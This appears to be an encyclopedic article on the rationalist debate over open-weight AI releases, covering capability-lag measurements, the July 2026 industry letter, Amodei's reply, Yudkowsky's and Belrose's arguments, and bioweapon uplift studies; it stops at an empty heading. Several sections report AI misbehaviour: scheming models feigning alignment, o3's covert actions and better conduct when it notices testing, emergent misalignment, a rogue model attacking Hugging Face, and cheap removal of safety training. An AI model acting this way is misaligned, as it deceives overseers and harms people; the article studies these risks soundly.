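# Rationalist critiques of open-weight AI and the replies of its defenders

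## What open-weight release is and how the dispute began

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Since 2015, writers around the online forum LessWrong have argued that publishing the weights of the most capable models is dangerous. Others, many of them from the same forum, have answered that keeping those weights private is worse.

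The critics' two main arguments are that openness makes loss of control more likely and that nobody can enforce the safeguards of a released model. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The defenders' main concern is power concentration. They argue that if only closed models exist, a few companies, governments or people may gain lasting dominance through control of AI. The dispute reached Washington in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and much of the American technology industry signed a letter asking the government not to restrict models like it.

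### What a download gives you

A large language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. When someone types a request to one of these closed models in an app, the company's computers run the model and send back an answer, but the user never receives the model itself.

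That arrangement lets the company log requests, block some of them, ban accounts, or withdraw the model. These measures and the refusals the developer trains into the model are its safeguards.

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines with no company watching. They can also study its internals and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on records it can't send to an outside firm, while someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing to help with weapons. In the second case, critics worry about uplift, which is how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it.

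The largest models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). But few people need to run it themselves. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

An open-weight release is permanent because the developer cannot delete other people's copies. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works for everyone who kept it. Critics often call this spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many actors "proliferation."

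"Open weights" also differs from "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code, so others can read, change and rebuild it. Weights are the product of training, and a company can publish them while keeping the training data and code secret. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in Scientific American that organisations adopting such a model "might not know what's in there". Licences can also restrict use. Willison notes that K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot uses the term "open weight", but many older contributions to the dispute say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are public.

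### The people in the dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason better. The rationalist community that grew up around it is a loose network of readers and bloggers with a strong interest in probability, decision-making and the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had already been writing about those risks for years, and he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long-running newsletter on AI that many rationalists read. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, has argued against Yudkowsky's view of the danger. She worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models.

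LessWrong has no single position on openness. Its index of posts on the subject, *Open Source AI*, includes "We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models", but the highest-scoring post on the list is a sceptical look at the evidence that open models help bioterrorists.

### From OpenAI to Kimi

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab, and its founders promised to encourage their researchers to publish papers and code and to share any patents with the world. (Yudkowsky came to regard that founding as a disaster.) In 2019, however, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months, citing possible misuse, and from 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an interface.

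In February 2023 Meta gave AI researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. That July Meta released Llama 2 to the general public.

On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop publishing model weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation". insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carries the event notice, in which the organiser, Holly Elmore, objected that Meta, unlike other top laboratories, planned to keep publishing them. Others held that an open approach was the only way to ensure trust in AI, according to the news report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. Rationalists also disagreed about the protest. Some pointed out that Meta's models trailed the best closed ones and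 gave alignment researchers something to experiment on. Elmore was more concerned that Meta would keep releasing weights as its models got stronger.

Open-weight models did get stronger, though Chinese companies took the lead. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, about four months after OpenAI had shown the first model of that type. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available through Moonshot's interface on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its release that day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. They contain 2.8 trillion numbers, of which the model uses roughly 104 billion at a time,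 according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

As of December 2026 K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model. The strongest American one is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December.

### How far behind open models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Much of the policy argument depends on how long this lag is. If a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) is good at breaking into computer networks, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can run a similar model unsupervised.

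Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* just after K3's announcement that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to "say 3-5 months". This was his judgement rather than a measurement. The blogger Scott Alexander, another prominent rationalist, puts the gap at about six months.

The most recent measurement is in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a broad index of abilities and counted the days between the two releases. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, K3 was 95, K3.1 Pro was 64 and Ergo was 175. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier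 with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Other measurements from 2026 differ by a factor of two or more. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, used seventeen sets of test problems. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public sets and by eight to ten months on the private ones. The team suspects that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. It also lists reasons the lag on private tests might be overstated, such as faulty hosting of open models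 during testing. The analysis predates K3.

The lag also seems to be longer in hacking than in general ability, and hacking is one of the abilities that critics fear most:

- In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* recalled.
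- The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, estimated four to seven months for the best open model of June 2026, down from six to ten for earlier ones.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of 16 October.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint government test, compared K3 with the most capable closed models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The closed models turned about 20 of the flaws into a full takeover, and K3 turned none. But K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the simulation had no active defenders.

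At the end of 2026, the best open model is about three months behind the best closed model on a broad index, and roughly six months behind on the latest estimate of cyber capabilities. Lambert's and Alexander's estimates are both within the measured range.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

K3 alarmed people in Washington as well as in Silicon Valley. The Trump administration had been considering measures that included sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts.

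NVIDIA's copy of the first version of the letter lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI abstained at first but later signed. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

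The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want targeted legal and commercial remedies for the unlawful copying of closed models, but oppose sweeping limits on distillation. Their case is mostly economic. They argue that open models lower prices, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

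They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, for three reasons. Defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as good as the attackers'. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. Open models also let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. They support this last claim with the record of open-source software and cite no tests of AI models. It isn't obvious that the analogy holds, because a fix to a published program protects the people who install it, while an attacker can keep using the unfixed model.

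Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

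His larger fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks it doesn't matter to that danger whether the weights are public. His second concern is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may carry more risk because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights. He asks for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He writes that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

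Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case but rejects the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants testing to settle the question. The same test could still restrict open models more, because a company whose closed model fails can add filters and monitoring on its own servers, whereas the developer of an open model has to change the weights or withhold them.

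The main positions, in brief:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Spreading powerful AI makes loss of control likelier. |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public. |
| Holly Elmore | Meta should stop publishing weights, because release is irreversible. |
| Nora Belrose | AI is controllable, and concentrated power is the greater danger. |
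| Nathan Lambert | Open models are good for society so long as they stay some months behind the closed frontier. |
| Signatories of the July 2026 letter | Government should support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. |
| Dario Amodei | No ban, but the same mandatory testing for capable open and closed models. |

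## Yudkowsky's argument from loss of control, and Belrose's reply

Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to end in catastrophe, and he thinks publishing it makes that even more likely. He gave his reasons in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose hosts had invited him to talk about ChatGPT. In Bankless' *Full Transcript*, he recalls a 2015 conference on AI risk that Elon Musk attended. He had hoped that powerful people were finally going to take the danger seriously, but the conference led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

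His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is safe.
2. If somebody finds a way, the system will probably be safe only because its operators limit how much thinking it can put into a task.
3. A system capable enough to protect the world could also destroy it once those limits were gone.
4. Anyone who has a copy can take the limits off.
5. Publishing the system therefore lets every recipient decide whether to keep the limits, and one bad decision is enough.

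Yudkowsky describes step 4 as taking "the bounds off the for loops". A for loop is a piece of code that repeats an instruction, and its bound is the number of repeats allowed. Step 5 is where openness multiplies the danger. Suppose a hundred groups hold copies and each has an independent 1% chance of removing the limits. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (These numbers are only an illustration. Yudkowsky gives none.)

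Yudkowsky supports step 1 with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only to make more copies of their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training similarly rewards an AI for success at a task, and he sees no reason to expect the resulting system to want exactly what its trainers rewarded. He thinks researchers could solve this problem in fifty years if they could retry as often as they liked, but he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone.

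Before he helped to found OpenAI, Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Yudkowsky called the phrase inaccurate but borrowed it to attack the project: "Open sourcing all the demon summoning circles is not the correct solution." OpenAI's founders were worried about which people would control AI, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody would control it.

The numbered argument concerns a system that didn't exist in 2023. Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero, so his objection to publishing models of that generation must instead be that it helps everyone else build the next generation sooner. He made the same objection on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023. Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a machine-written summary of the interview, reports that he firmly opposed open-sourcing GPT-4 because it could bring catastrophe closer, and that he thought this outweighed any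 help to safety researchers.

### Why closing the models would not satisfy him

When a Bankless host suggested keeping AI knowledge private, Yudkowsky objected that keeping everything closed and in the right hands "will also kill you". He said that if he ran OpenAI, he would rename it "ClosedAI", stop seeking publicity, and look for systems that are easier to align, but he would still expect to fail. He also pointed out that somebody might steal a closed system and remove its limits, so releasing it only makes the theft unnecessary.

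In 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. A hostile review, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarises its thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than humans they will kill everyone as a side effect. This argument applies to closed models as much as to open ones. The book proposes an international halt, and MIRI's technical governance team helped to draft a treaty for its website.

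MIRI's Malo Bourgon addressed openness more directly in evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said that openly spreading ever more capable systems could produce an unstable world that nobody can control. He gave the example of a model that can help discover drugs but might also help someone create a bioweapon. He sees openness as making an existing danger worse, but added that "we should open source all the ones we can" where a model carries no such risk.

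### The 2015 version and OpenAI's private answer

Alexander (2015) made a similar case in *Should AI Be Open?*, published within a week of OpenAI's launch. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that many AIs belonging to many people would stop the occasional bad actor, much as decent people collectively contain criminals. Alexander replied that this assumes people can control their AIs.

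Alexander pictured a race between two researchers. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident that it's safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Good can win only if she starts well ahead, with most of the best researchers on her side. If she publishes her work, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while she is still testing. Alexander wrote that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of research.

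Alexander stated the two assumptions on which the story depends. One is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it so quickly that there is little time to react. The other is that a powerful AI is very difficult to control unless its makers prepare beforehand. He accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power through a monopoly. But monopoly didn't frighten him much compared with extinction, because Microsoft had once looked unbeatable too and governments can break companies up.

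On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his OpenAI co-founders an email that linked to the essay, and Ilya Sutskever, the lab's research director, answered the same morning. He fairly summarised, and didn't dispute, the worry that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

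The exchange became public in 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It shows that about three weeks after the launch, two founders already expected OpenAI to become less open. They weren't entirely secretive about it. In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, said in an answer he prepared for a Wired fact-checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

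### Computing power

Alexander has since withdrawn part of his argument. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he explains that he and the other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained it to become a frontier laboratory. In fact, training a better model takes an enormous amount of computing power. Alexander writes that most people who download an open model can use it but can't improve it.

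This is a good objection to the original Dr. Amoral story, in which a download and a supercomputer were enough. A careless hobbyist can't set the pace of frontier research in 2026. The objection is weaker against Sutskever's version, because he specified from the start that the unscrupulous party had the hardware, and some governments and companies do have it.

It also does not affect step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument. Fine-tuning is cheap, and Alexander says in the same essay that anyone can download an open model and retrain it to hack. So "can't improve upon it" has to mean that they can't advance the frontier, though they can still change what the model does.

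How much protection the need for computing power gives also depends on what the model can do. On Bankless, Yudkowsky said the obvious critical threshold was an AI that "can write the next AI". Someone who downloaded such a model could use it in place of a research staff. They would still have to pay for the computers to run its experiments, so some of the obstacle would remain.

### Belrose's case that AI is controllable

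Belrose disputes step 1 in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which argues against a moratorium on AI research. Much of her case rests on what she calls the white-box argument. Parents and dog trainers work on black boxes, because they can reward or punish behaviour but can't see or adjust the connections in the brain that produce it. AI developers, by contrast, can read every weight in a model and change any of them at almost no cost.

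They do this through gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. A program runs the model on some examples and measures its error, L. For every weight w, it calculates how L would change if w changed slightly. It then replaces each w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size, to move the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this until the model stops improving.

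Belrose thinks this makes deception hard to sustain. Gradient descent acts on the whole network, including any part that might be involved in secret planning. It tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and a murder plot doesn't help a model earn better ratings from humans. She therefore expects training to make the plot less likely, and calls gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". She is also encouraged by the brain's reward system, which adjusts neural circuits using quite simple signals and reliably gives people empathy for their friends and an instinct to care for their children.

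Belrose also rejects the claim that we get only one attempt. Neural networks improve with computing power, but with diminishing returns, so she expects each generation to be only modestly stronger than the last. Researchers can then use well-tested AIs to help align the next ones. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI lies in the possibility of a sudden jump in progress. She therefore shares Alexander's 2015 view that such a jump, or "hard takeoff", would be very dangerous, but disagrees with him about whether to expect one.

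Later in 2023 she and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, published "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. A third essay argued against a common reason for thinking the risk is higher.

### The attack on counting arguments

A counting argument has the form "there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason not to." *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the usual example, that a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. On Bankless, Yudkowsky similarly placed all of humanity in one small corner of a giant sphere of possible minds.

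Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, took their main example of a counting argument from the researcher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it plans to gain power. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well in training and pursue the goal later, whereas honest good behaviour requires fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers and training will probably produce one.

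Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. By the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, meaning that they memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. Their example is a network trained on just 992 problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 problems right. Nearly all of these functions are useless on the remaining pairs, yet real networks learn to add.

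Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks exist by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Many were close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data, so counting those networks is little help in predicting which one we'll get.

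They also doubt that an AI contains a separate "goal" that training could get wrong. They see a goal as a description of how a system behaves. Belrose had earlier written, in a comment under her first essay, that to internalise a goal is to "keep pursuing the goal in new situations". On this view, alignment is a question of how well training carries over to new cases, which researchers can study by experiment.

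The parody succeeds against counting on its own. Some readers who disagreed with other parts of the essay conceded that the strict version of Carlsmith's argument was very weak. But the failure of an argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming won't happen. One reader objected that networks generalise well today because researchers spent years finding methods that made them do so. Nobody had yet done the same for scheming, and if Yudkowsky is right there may be only one chance. Yudkowsky's own case also leans on evolution and on the lack of any proven technique, so it would survive the loss of the giant sphere. (Belrose considers the evolution analogy debunked as well.)

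### The replies on LessWrong

The reply that matters most for open weights came from Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) granted for the sake of argument that control has an easy technical solution, but he was still pessimistic because people might not use it.

Byrnes gives several reasons why someone would build an AI that persistently pursues a goal and works around obstacles. Some people want to win a war or make a fortune, and will think such an AI is the best way to do it. Others will think it wrong to create minds that only obey, or will trust a guardrail that doesn't work. A few believe AI is the next step in evolution and don't mind if humanity ends. He therefore expects a future with both supervised and uncontrolled AIs. He thinks human survival would then depend on regulation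 and on whether attack is easier than defence. In his view, reasonable people can disagree about the outcome, but they can't reasonably put the risk as low as 1%.

He also objected that Pope and Belrose were describing language models, and that future AI may learn differently. A person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so the claim about secret plots doesn't hold for every kind of learning. Belrose replied that her argument required only some form of white-box optimisation, not a language model.

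Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, thought the white-box argument was too optimistic. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but saw "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding" them, and thought research into what the weights mean was slow. A commenter under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* suggested that AIs smarter than their overseers might behave well until their work became too difficult for a human to check.

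### Whether control survives release

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* contains no argument for publishing weights. In it, Belrose warns that enforcing a worldwide pause would risk permanent tyranny. Others can infer "open weights are safe" from "AI is easy to align", but only if they also assume that people who download a model will want to keep it aligned.

The white-box argument can't establish that premise. Someone who downloads a model gets the same access to its weights as its developer. If Belrose is right that this access makes a model easy to control, they can easily make it do whatever they want. She and Pope even count jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals, as a method of controlling AI. Jailbreaks do give the user control, but they are a failure of control for the developer who trained the refusals.

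So even if Belrose's optimism is correct, it removes only one route to loss of control. People would be less likely to build an AI that nobody knows how to align, but someone might still build a power-seeking one deliberately or carelessly. But her view makes Altman's old answer, that good AIs could fight bad ones, much stronger. Yudkowsky had dismissed it because he thought nobody could make a good one. If alignment is easy, most AIs could be good, and the few dangerous ones would face a great deal of opposition. That would help only if defence can keep up with attack, a question Byrnes left open.

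Experiments since then have given Belrose mixed support. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model for covert actions, such as withholding information it should have shared. The model took such actions in 13% of test cases, so its ordinary training hadn't removed the tendency. Further training aimed at the problem cut the rate to 0.4%. It is unclear how much this drop supports Belrose, because the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, and the researchers found that noticing made it behave better.

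In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. An open-weight model from Alibaba showed a weaker form of the same effect. OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples undid the damage, which is the sort of easy correction Belrose would predict. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model to write code may never ask it about anything else.

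## Mowshowitz's argument that released safeguards cannot be enforced

Zvi Mowshowitz shares Yudkowsky's worry about what a powerful AI would want, but his main argument against open weights assumes only that some people want to do harm and that a model can help them. He has made this argument so often that he reuses its heading. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), published the week after the industry's open-weights letter, the heading is "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

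Mowshowitz argues that developers can't enforce a safeguard on a copy they don't control, so a released model is as dangerous as it would be with every safeguard removed. He allows that a release might still be worth the danger, and that people can disagree about how capable a model has to be before the danger is serious.

### Why safeguards don't survive the download

Anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in 2024 that his team could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. Meta had also published "base" versions of its models, which never had that training.

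A company that runs a closed model has other defences when refusals fail. Ladish pointed out that OpenAI could shut down an obviously malicious fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, while Meta could do nothing of the kind with Llama. The difference came up again in July 2026, after an OpenAI model went rogue and attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Altman told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated it. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. Mowshowitz supports the bill and notes that open-weight models can't have a kill switch. (The model that caused the trouble was, of course, a closed one.)

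A released model can also become more dangerous after its developer tests it, because people build better tools around it and find better ways to train it. In *Llama Llama-3-405B* (2024), Mowshowitz argued that testers should therefore get a version with no safeguards and be free to strengthen it. Meta had reported that its 405-billion-parameter model gave "insignificant uplift" for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons. He said this result would count as evidence only if the testers had used a deliberately unsafe version, and even then only partially.

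Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In a June 2025 retrospective, reprinted in *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz described how DeepSeek had rushed out R1 as soon as it was viable. DeepSeek's paper listed faults that the company hadn't had time to fix. DeepSeek fixed them in a May 2025 update but couldn't recall the January version. These faults mostly affected quality rather than safety, but the company couldn't have recalled a version with a dangerous fault either.

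Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued when he released the 405B model that China would steal the weights of closed models anyway. If so, their safeguards aren't enforceable either. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim replied that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, whereas a release gives it to everyone. Even if Zuckerberg was right about China, theft by one government wouldn't give the model to every criminal. Heim also thought weights were easier to protect than ideas, because the files are hundreds of gigabytes.

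Zuckerberg also compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system that many people inspect for flaws. Mowshowitz answered that Linux users want their software secure, and that a flaw mostly hurts the person running it. But someone who fine-tunes a model for fraud wants it to be unsafe for other people.

### His forecasts and how they fared

Mowshowitz has been much calmer about particular models than his heading suggests. In *On Llama 3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* (April 2024), he called the release of the two smaller Llama 3 models a normal business decision. He put the chance that a model in the class of the coming 400B version would be directly safe to release at between 99% and 99.9%. He objected mainly that Meta seemed to have no plan for people who stripped out the safeguards, beyond hoping that the full model wasn't very dangerous. He also wanted Zuckerberg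 to say what model capability would make him stop releasing weights.

| Date | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Releasing Llama 4 will "probably" be fine, though he isn't confident. | No known disaster. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and was a disappointment. |
| July 2024 | Nothing especially bad will come of the 405B model. | No known disaster. |
| July 2026 | There is about a 10% chance of regretting K3's release, and about 2% that it is a serious mistake. | No known disaster after four months, but it is early. |
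| July 2026 | An open model will probably reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos within a year, perhaps by the end of 2026. | Close, and possibly already true. |

The first three results are weak evidence about whether his probabilities were right, since a run of harmless releases would be likely whether the chance of disaster each time was 1% or 0.1%. But they suggest that he expected danger too early. When Llama 2 came out in 2023, he named Llama 4 as the release to worry about, but his review of Llama 4 was titled "Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything". In 2026 he conceded that the minimum dangerous level "has proven higher than I expected".

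Mowshowitz also worried that the Llama 405B model would help America's rivals. Chinese companies did take the lead in open models soon afterwards. But DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their own large models, so it's hard to say how much Llama contributed.

Mowshowitz expected some open model to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened. This is the most useful of his forecasts because he specified the dangerous level in advance. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and Mowshowitz puts it in a different category from earlier models because it can assemble a whole cyberattack by itself and work at scale. K3 fell well short of the best closed models in the joint government test on browser flaws.

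Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from around March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro's weights. So he seems roughly right about the timing, though confirming it would require comparing K3.1 Pro directly with Mythos Preview.

If such a model is public, Mowshowitz expects that defenders will fix some of the software flaws in time and that everyone will live with the damage from the rest. He doesn't expect anyone to make the model itself safe. He also thinks containing much more advanced open models would require extensive surveillance.

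### 1a3orn and the missing comparison

Someone could accept everything Mowshowitz says about safeguards and still doubt that removing them does much harm. *Propaganda or Science*, published in November 2023 by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, examines the evidence on biological weapons, the harm critics mentioned most.

1a3orn followed up the biological citations in "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. Good evidence, 1a3orn wrote, would have to show two things:

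- **Substitution.** The model gives people information they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook.
- **The blocker.** Lack of that information is what stops people from making a biological weapon. If the real obstacle is equipment or materials, a better explanation won't help much. Refined uranium is the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

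None of the cited sources showed both. Anthropic had said that experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models and that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, but it hadn't published the data. Another paper was openly speculative and didn't settle whether chatbots teach dangerous subjects better than search engines do. The experiment that policy papers cited most, "Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?", gave chatbots to students without scientific training and recorded what they found out. No group attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show what the chatbots had added.

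While 1a3orn was writing, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) published a similar experiment in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 hackathon participants to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain a dangerous virus, using both Meta's Llama 2 and a version altered so that it wouldn't refuse. The original nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information they needed, though one participant came very close. The researchers concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were.

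The hackathon is good evidence that refusals don't last once a model's weights are released. Creating the altered version of Llama 2 cost about $200, while the researchers estimated that training the original cost several million dollars. But the hackathon had no group with only a search engine, so it couldn't show whether the model helped participants more than the internet would have. 1a3orn mocked the conclusion by imagining that Google had arrived in 2020 and researchers had warned that it made journal articles too easy to find.

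1a3orn also noticed that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations behind these papers, and suspected that it was paying for research that could reach only one conclusion. A commenter who had spent a year and a half at another organisation funded by the charity recalled only one case of it asking for a specific project.

A co-author of the hackathon study joined the discussion and accepted the main criticism. The co-author wrote that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one it didn't show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the co-author still expected future models to raise it significantly, because they behave like "cheap domain experts" who can answer a beginner's questions, and asked doubters whether they'd also bet that AI would do almost nothing for drug research in the next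 three to ten years.

Other commenters under *Propaganda or Science* objected that the policy paper was about future models and explicitly didn't call existing ones too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the post should have paid more attention to this, but replied that the paper made claims about models indefinitely far in the future and then recommended policies that would start soon. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the hackathon, said researchers often can't publish their most persuasive evidence because it might help an attacker. 1a3orn thought people who want laws passed based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach", and should invite critics to work with them and pay them for their time.

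A supporter of open models also conceded that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was "ultimately a losing argument", since AI was becoming useful for almost everything. But he said the same was true of paper and electric light, and he wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with other work.

1a3orn was right that the 2023 experiments were poor evidence of uplift. Stronger conclusions required trials with a proper comparison group.

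### What controlled trials have found

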